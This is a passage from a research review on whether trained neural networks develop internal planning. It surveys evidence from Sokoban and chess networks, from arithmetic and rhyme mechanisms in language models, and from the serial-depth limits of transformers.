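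| Images | Training examples | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, gradient descent | Random errors per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

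Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the dataset grows. It does shrink in percentage points, falling from 30.2 to 13.5 on the digits. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose on the digits with both of the other architectures, while on clothes it fell with all three. (These figures are for gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. With small batches, the pattern on the digits was mixed.) The experiment therefore supports a substantial effect of architecture, but it leaves open whether the two methods would ever perform equally well.

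Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random sampling can generalise in networks with continuously varying weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we sample a larger network of width W and depth D that fits n examples. Its chance of being wrong on a new example, beyond a chosen tolerance, is at most roughly

wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 5, this gives 7,500/n. It falls to 10% at 75,000 examples, though the omitted factors would raise the requirement. The reason is the same as in the 100-weight example, because a small solution fits inside a large network in an enormous number of ways. A version of the result still holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

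### Simple answers and untidy insides

The Picbreeder and random-sampling results seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. The evolved and trained skull networks compute almost exactly the same function, and gradient descent trained on every pixel, so the comparison did not measure accuracy on held-out pixels. The sampling experiments measured accuracy on new examples but not how a network reached its answers, and a network with one symmetry rule can score as well as a network with two matching copies.

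Both results can therefore be true. The architecture could make simple functions common, while most of the networks that compute those functions have untidy insides. Lehman and Stanley expect unified structure to be rare among the networks that solve a given problem. Do and colleagues make a similar argument with a formula. If a picture needs P distinct parts, the share of fitting networks with a tidy structure is at most

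W!/((W − P)!·W^(P(L−1)))

for width W and depth L. For four parts and three layers, this gives one in 10,000 at width 8 and one in 100,000 at width 16. The formula supports the idea that tidy networks become rarer with width. It also undermines part of their own explanation, which assumes that almost every fitting network is tidy at the best size. If tidy networks are as rare as the formula implies, a random network that happened to draw the skull would probably look more like the trained one inside than the evolved one.

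Network size explains the disagreement less well. Peleg and Hein found that width didn't help random sampling, while Pakman and colleagues found that it usually did. The tasks also differ. A network that reproduces one skull has little need for a general rule about skulls, whereas a digit classifier has to handle many versions of each digit. That may explain why the skull network could match its target without using symmetry, but it doesn't show that a digit classifier has a tidy structure.

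Architecture seems to account for much of networks' bias towards simple functions. Gradient descent also contributes, because it still led by 5 to 14 percentage points at 600 examples in Pakman and colleagues' experiments with the whole dataset. It is less clear what produced the tidy internal structure of the Picbreeder networks. The candidates include human taste, the lack of a target, gradual growth and repeated selection among mutated offspring. The fixed-target runs suggest that scoring whole pictures wasn't enough.

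None of these networks plans, because drawing a pixel or naming a digit doesn't involve choosing actions. A general planner would need the kind of reuse that the evolved skull network shows, but a network can reuse a rule everywhere without comparing alternatives.

The volume argument suggests that a planner might appear when there are enough different mazes to solve and the architecture can repeat a step. A search procedure would then probably constrain fewer weights than lists of turns, so random sampling would favour the planner without any detailed credit assignment. Testing this by sampling would be difficult, since Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours for a network that classified 600 small images.

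## Sokoban and chess networks that plan

Sampling random networks until one plans is impractical, but researchers can train a network on puzzles that reward planning and then examine its internal computation. There are two arguments that gradient descent should rarely produce search inside a network.

### Computation and loops

Search takes computation, and a trained network has a fixed amount of it. Suppose a network has 50 layers and needs ten of them to predict where one plan leads. It can check five plans one after another, but then has no layers left to choose among them. A network full of good heuristics could use all 50 layers to recognise a strong move directly. The main advantage of search is that it can be described briefly, and gradient descent does little to reward short descriptions.

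In this compute argument, "search" means only a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. An exception to the argument is randomly generated mazes, where heuristics may have few regularities to exploit and search could then be the best use of the layers.

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, the LessWrong draft, bases an argument about loops on the difference between genes, which act throughout a lifetime, and weights, which act once per pass. To evaluate five options in turn, a standard network would need five copies of the evaluating machinery in different places, and the author thinks it would be a big coincidence for gradient descent to produce matching copies. A footnote exempts recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and which the author finds a bit scarier.

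### A regression step inside a transformer

The draft is unfinished because its author found a paper that seemed to refute its thesis. The author posted the incomplete text, saying that the thesis had been "empirically falsified years ago", and conceded the point in the comments. After more thought, the author decided that the paper's finding was too narrow to refute the thesis, and added a note saying that the thesis still stood.

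The draft doesn't name the paper, but the formulas in its comments fit work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, probably *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on small regression problems. Each problem gives some inputs and outputs that follow the rule y = w·x, with a different w for each problem, and the network has to predict y for one more x. A single layer with a simplified form of attention, the operation that moves information between positions, learned to do nearly the same thing as one step of gradient descent.

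The two calculations have the same form. If we start from w = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error with step size η, we get w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …). The prediction for a new input x is then

η(y₁·x₁x + y₂·x₂x + …).

In simplified attention, each earlier item has a "key" and a "value", and the new item has a "query". Attention multiplies each value by the match between that item's key and the query, then adds the results. If the keys are the earlier x's, the values are the y's and the query is the new x, attention computes the same sum.

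Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true w is 2, and η = 0.1. The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, which predicts 3 for an input of 3 instead of the correct 6. A second layer could take another step, to w = 1.5, and predict 4.5. In this example, each further step halves the remaining error.

One commenter on the unfinished draft pointed out that this removes much of the need for coincidence. A layer that takes one useful step reduces the error even if no other layer does the same, so training can reinforce each copy separately. Another commenter linked a rebuttal, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*.

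The author had good reason to restore the thesis. Attention is already so close to a gradient step that we learn little from the result about optimizers that resemble the architecture less. The network is also a learned optimizer only in a limited sense, since it improves one estimate by a few steps. It isn't a planner, because a regression problem has no actions to choose between.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

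Sokoban is a much better test. In this computer game, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a marked target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. AI researchers generally use levels with four boxes in an area of 8 × 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 such levels without giving it a simulator of the game or a search routine. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. Training used a policy gradient, with rewards measured against the network's own forecast.

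The network stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. It updates every square by applying the same small filters to the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The main version has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries the results over to the next move. Guez and colleagues compared it with other designs on levels that weren't used in training.

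| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main recurrent network | 80% | 99% |
| Large network without recurrence (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary image-style network | 25% | 92% |
| Network structured to simulate the future (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | 5% | 74% |
| Network structured as a search tree (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |
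| Network structured for a standard planning calculation (VIN) | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with planning built into their structure performed worse than the best general-purpose ones. The main network did better when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level. The extra computation let it solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without a grid layout didn't improve.

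Guez and colleagues defined planning by this kind of behaviour, which leaves open what happens inside the network. Extra time could help because the network searches further, or because its heuristics need several rounds to converge.

### Reading a plan before the moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the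 board itself, so the network, rather than the probes, had computed these future events.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, usually connecting boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tried to read the plan as a list, with a separate probe for each of the next ten actions. Those probes did only slightly better than the board-only versions, so the network seems to store its plan as a map.

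Bush and colleagues showed that the network's map of future moves helps to control what it does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read "never". They also inserted the direction of the first step on the long route, and left the network to work out the rest. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

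The maps also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the network at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. Within two more rounds of computation, the plan sent the other box to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network replaced the route. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, but on average over 1,000 levels, the map became steadily better during five forced idle steps at predicting what the network would later do. Early in training, idle steps helped the network only once the probes could detect a plan in it.

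In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another copy and found that its plan predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step loses points. Most of these circles start within the first five steps, and the plan improves faster during them than during other steps at that stage of a level. Forcing the player to idle for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the player then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels. Reward had apparently reinforced walking in circles because it delays irreversible pushes until the plan is better.

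### How the filters build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them are path channels, which represent future paths. A typical one is active wherever a box will later move right. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

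Suppose a box stands in a corridor, four squares to the left of a target. The network builds the route in several steps:

1. Filters that respond to the picture activate the "right" channel near the box and, separately, near the target.
2. Other filters copy this activity one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet.
3. Weaker filters pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn when it can't continue straight.
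4. Walls create negative activity, which spreads back along the route. A path that runs into a wall fades, and another path can grow from an earlier junction.
5. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The copying filters contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push, although nobody trained the network to predict this. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the copying and suppressing filters in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

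It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal score for each plan and didn't find one, and the benefit of extra time didn't correlate with how much work a standard search program needed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. The 2025 study found competition between directions on a single square, with activity that behaves somewhat like a score. Targets make this activity positive and obstacles make it negative, but it doesn't include the points lost per step. The network prefers short routes because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

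They think this settles whether learned optimizers that act towards goals exist. The network is a planner by this report's definition, since it represents possible sequences of pushes, drops those that run into obstacles and acts on what remains. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "objective", because the network builds and prunes pieces of routes rather than listing complete plans and ranking them.

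This also weakens the compute argument. The filters act on every square at once, so the network can extend several routes in the time it takes to extend one, and making ten plans needn't take ten times as many layers as making one. But Sokoban levels are random and full of traps, so they resemble the mazes that are exceptions to the compute argument.

The route planner that Jolley and Channon evolved also spreads activity from square to square by repeatedly applying the same small filter everywhere. Jolley and Channon used whole-individual scores and Guez and colleagues used gradients, but both methods produced related solutions in architectures with a grid and a loop. The Sokoban network learned to solve a harder problem, because it also had to work out which box should go to which target and in what order.

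### What the loop and the levels contribute

Recurrence helps because it lets the network apply the same filters again and continue a plan from one move to the next. It isn't enough by itself, because the recurrent network without a grid layout finished at 74%. Guez and colleagues also tried nine different layers that run once per move instead of three that run three times. The nine-layer network learned more slowly at first but finished at 94% on medium-difficulty levels, against 91.5% for the three-layer network. One layer repeated nine times did worse than both on the standard levels. Distinct layers therefore seem to matter at least as much as repeating layers within a move, although all three designs carry information from one move to the next.

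Better evidence comes from a network with no recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet of 24 blocks, each with its own weights, and could read planned moves from it too. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the player up to about the sixteenth. Editing these plans changed the network's behaviour. It had a complete working plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels they show. They call these results preliminary, but Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that affected behaviour in a ResNet. Both results count against the loop argument, because gradient descent had to shape each stage of these plans in separate weights.

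Guez and colleagues tested whether varied levels matter by training networks on fewer of them. With 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller network with one layer and no repeats, the gap was 33.5 points. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved fewer even of their training levels, perhaps because a small set contains too few easy levels to learn from first. So variety matters, as the toy model predicts, but a network with more layers and repeats needs less of it. These experiments measured solved levels and didn't probe for plans, so they don't show how much variety a network needs before it forms a plan.

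The networks' planning transfers reasonably well to new layouts. The main network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5 points on levels with seven, while the small one lost 18.5. Bush and colleagues found that their network connected boxes to targets even on boards with no player, where no plan could be carried out.

The network did worse on larger boards. The part that picks the move accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes in 2024. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. It also solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15, but failed on those of 16 × 16 or larger, however long it had to compute. After Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-copying filters 1.2 times stronger in 2025, it solved zigzags on boards up to 25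 × 25. The learned procedure works at that size, but in the original network, activity dies out along a very long route.

The network is not a general planner, because its goal is always to push boxes onto targets, wherever they are on the board. The same architecture learned other games, including a simplified Pac-Man, but each game required training a new network. Bush and colleagues have preliminary probe results for one of those networks. They consider it an open question whether planning would also emerge in ordinary networks and environments without such a convenient structure.

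### Looking ahead in chess

There is less reason to expect planning in chess than in Sokoban, because chess has more useful shortcuts. A strong player can choose many moves from how the position looks. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass without recurrence. It is still rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

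The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it moves the knight.

They tested this by making a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered version. Replacing the activity at the third move's destination in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered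 square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to only 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. They blocked this connection by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could predict the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

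The loop argument correctly predicts that Leela, which has no loop to reuse a single copy, would learn the same rules of movement dozens of times. It has 22 attention heads (separate units within its layers) that follow the way a knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly across the layers. This way of looking ahead is bulky, as the draft's author expected, but gradient descent still produced it.

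Leela's training gave it very detailed feedback. During practice games, the hand-written search explored possible continuations, and the network learned to predict how often the search had visited each legal move. Each position therefore provided a target for every legal move, and backpropagation computed a correction for every weight. If dense credit built only shallow heuristics, Leela should have learned only those. However, a planner produced the targets, and this may have favoured look-ahead. The network never saw the steps of the search, so it had to learn its own method of reaching the same conclusions. Still, the Sokoban networks are better evidence that planning can emerge without a planner to imitate.

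Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Leela therefore qualifies as a planner in some positions but may rely on pattern recognition alone in others.

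### Correct moves that Leela drops

A network that looks ahead may still not play the right move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have chosen after each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection rules. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

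The middle layers are weak players overall, so some of their right answers could be luck. But when the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The network had processed the winning line but played a different move. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead.

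Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. When they adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training target can't explain the errors, because the search would have put almost all of its weight on the right move. A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. A one-step search using the network's own estimates would therefore have ranked the right move above Leela's in those puzzles.

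Leela thus has both machinery that looks ahead and contextual preferences that can outweigh what the lookahead finds, although this debate treats the two as alternatives. These preferences resemble the shards that bid for and against plans in the juice example. The preference for safety may have formed because playing safe helps in most games and sound sacrifices are rare.

Leela handles positions it has never seen, but in one respect it is an even narrower planner than the Sokoban network, because it has no input for a goal, while a Sokoban level specifies where the boxes should go. A user can't ask Leela to lose quickly or to keep its queen even if that means losing the game, and these studies don't show whether its look-ahead could be used for any aim except winning.

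## Arithmetic, rhyme and reasoning in language models

Unlike Leela, a language model accepts any goal a user can put into words. This gives it the breadth a general planner would need, but it might instead be a very large collection of contextual heuristics that covers much of what people ask for. Small tasks such as subtraction and rhyming help distinguish these possibilities, because researchers can work out in advance what a rule or a plan would look like inside the network and then search for it.

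### Arithmetic from overlapping rules

Arithmetic provides the best evidence for heuristics. Children learn a single procedure for subtracting any two numbers digit by digit, and a network could in principle learn it too. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in the language models Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that each was a single token.

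Researchers ran a model on one arithmetic problem, replaced the output of one part of the network with that part's output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the middle and late layers compute the answer. The parts the researchers identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer on problems it could solve.

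Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, mattered much for any one operation. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to a particular remainder after division, or to a particular digit in a particular place. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules like these.

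A few rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, the rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results with a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would then leave only 158. In the network, each rule adds a little to the scores of the answers it fits, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

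Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall further because the other rules still favoured the right answer. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each problem brought accuracy close to zero.

Pythia's developers had saved copies of it during training, so the researchers could check whether the heuristics replaced some earlier method. They found no sign of one. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, saved after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, already relied on heuristics, and the model went on adding more. We would expect this if the second claim is true, because a rule that narrows down the answer reduces the error as soon as it appears, whereas a procedure for borrowing and carrying helps only when several parts work together.

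Some of the rules describe their neurons only loosely, however, since the researchers counted a match if a rule covered at least 60% of the problems to which a neuron contributed most. The models also read "226" as one token, which makes it awkward to calculate digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read single digits might work differently. The heuristics could therefore result as much from how developers split text into tokens as from gradient descent.

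### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. One short law generates all the data. The model's predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in orbits it hadn't seen.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

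F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like this law, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the forces. The researchers gave it that training, and its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas for the network's predictions, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the right law every time.

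Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a program that fits formulas to bad predictions will mostly describe the errors, which vary from sample to sample. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. Kepler predicted orbits very well from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them with forces.

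Their experiments with the board game Othello avoid this problem, since the moves played so far determine the whole board. Networks trained to predict moves usually chose legal ones. But when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended only on the board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network then trained to reconstruct the board often put some pieces in the wrong place but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

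This matters for planning because a planner has to predict what its actions will do. If its predictions are reliable only for the questions that came up in training, it will fail when given a new kind of goal. Gradient descent may not be the cause, though. On the simpler task of tracking a position on a short line, the transformer did worse than four recurrent or similar designs that were also trained by gradient descent.

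### A rhyme word chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both heuristics and planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, so they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which have one recognisable meaning. They traced how the features influenced each other and tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

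Claude adds 36 and 59 using two calculations at once. One group of features estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another computes the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Claude had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

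The rule for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where Claude was predicting the minute at which a measurement would end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. A rule that computes something very narrow can therefore be useful in many contexts, provided that other parts of the network detect when it applies. A model's successes in many different subjects might come from reusing such rules, without any comparison of alternatives.

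Rhyming seems to involve planning as well as rules. Researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to its choice of the word "like" partway through. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and chose different words to lead up to it.

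In 25 other poems, researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. With the "green" feature inserted after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Claude had selected an ending and used it to choose earlier words, which is part of what a planner does. The experiments don't show that it predicted several complete lines and compared them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their copy missed some of the features. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The study doesn't show how much of Claude's behaviour comes from planning, but it does show that one network trained with gradients can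 contain both kinds of machinery.

### Small plans in open models

In 2026, several groups looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to its activity at the end of a new line. Most of the models then rhymed with "pain" about as often as they normally found a correct rhyme.

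To test whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. In the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", for example, the missing word was "trick". If a model can produce "trick" or a word that rhymes with it without seeing the first line, the rest of the second line must prepare for the rhyme. All the models did so more often than chance.

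Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more sceptical. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes both that word and suitable wording before it. Their simplest test was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". A model has to have the noun ready in order to choose "an" over the more common "a". In Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for words like "accountant" were active in weaker models too, and strengthening these features made those models write "an" much more often.

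They found much less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of 60%. But the words before the new rhyme led to it no better than those in the original second lines did, so the models had switched rhymes without preparing for the new one. Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, reached a more positive conclusion about planning. The two groups altered the models' activity in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

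Researchers can also read information from a network that the network does not use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. That result alone would suggest that all of these models plan the rhyme early. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This had a large effect only in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of that effect. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote.

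The mechanisms are also specific to their tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a planned rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model prepares an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning in Qwen-3 as "piecemeal", because a model may plan for "an accountant" but not for a couplet. These models seem to contain several small planning mechanisms, each tied to a context much as a heuristic is, rather than a single planner for every task.

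Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might develop late because it is complicated to learn, so a network will probably use up the simpler ways of reducing its error first. Pretraining may also put little pressure on a model to plan. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", training corrects that prediction and then supplies the right word, so the mistake causes no trouble later in the sentence. A model that learns from its own writing has to continue after its mistake, like the animal that eats its winter store too early. This is a reason to expect more planning from reinforcement learning than from text prediction. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models with further training after pretraining, but that training differed in several ways, so their result doesn't isolate the cause.

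### Five hundred steps for each token

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different explanation for shallow behaviour. Llama 3.1 405B can perform at most about 500 serial steps for each token, but gradient descent can store a huge number of patterns. They guess that the models of 2024 made up for a lack of depth by remembering an immense variety of skills and ways of speaking, with a lot of overlap between them.

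A trained model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, but not during ordinary pretraining, when it has to predict each word of somebody else's text in a single pass, without making notes first. If a mathematician spent an hour thinking between two sentences, the network still has only about 500 steps to predict how the second one begins. Pretraining therefore can't directly teach it to spend an hour thinking there too.

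The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps, because the additions can run in parallel as four pairs, then two, then one. By this count, Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,662 steps between tokens. That is over 20 times Llama's 500, although Gemma is a much smaller model, because each of Llama's steps contains many of these simpler ones.

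Both numbers are upper limits and don't show how much of the available depth a model uses. A limit of 500 steps leaves plenty of room for planning. The Sokoban network passed through three layers three times per move, and Jolley and Channon's route planner applied its filter 50 times. But the limit does rule out a long chain of dependent steps within one pass. Complexity theorists think that some problems need such chains, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning in an uncertain world is one of them. A network could therefore contain a planner that works well on short problems and fails on long ones, which from the outside would look much like shallowness.

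Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 collections and made them answer immediately. GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that models solve half the time has doubled roughly once a year, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks, which allowed written reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

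Some of their questions test memory more than reasoning, and for some they used an AI model to estimate how long a person would need. Still, both kinds of progress fit Yudkowsky and Soares's remark in August 2025 that models were becoming less shallow. They thought the remaining gap might close through steady improvement, better training on long reasoning, or a new architecture.

### Written reasoning and a single reward

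When a model reasons in writing, it produces one token, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again with the same weights. A solution of 10,000 tokens therefore uses each layer's weights 10,000 times and, counting 500 steps per token, can contain a chain of about 5 million steps. Results from the last layers can return to the first layers only as written tokens, which carry at most 17 bits each with Llama's vocabulary, but this still forms a loop. According to the unfinished draft essay, search is bulky in a transformer because a single pass has no loop. Written reasoning largely removes that obstacle, since the network needs only one set of weights for "try the next option and check it" and can apply them to option after option.

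Training with outcome reward scores the whole solution once. One commenter thought this undermined Starlight's argument from the long use of genes, because the same neurons now fire many more times before the reward arrives. Anyone who accepts the argument about genes should therefore expect this kind of training to favour general optimizers too. The commenter saw that as a reason to worry about models trained this way.

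The reply is good. Ten thousand uses is far fewer than a cortical neuron's 240 million, but the uses in a solution depend on each other, as decisions in a life do. A habit of checking intermediate results can prevent an error on the second page from ruining the tenth. This reduces the contrast with evolution in how long an attempt lasts, though each weight still gets its own correction. Long solutions to similar problems could still reinforce a narrow routine, so the training problems also need to vary.

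Written reasoning has the advantage that researchers can read it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They chose this game over chess because the models were less likely to have memorised good play. They could obtain the full reasoning for 14 models, 9,696 passages in all. They used GPT-5 to turn each passage into a tree of the moves and replies considered in it, and checked a sample against trees that people had drawn up.

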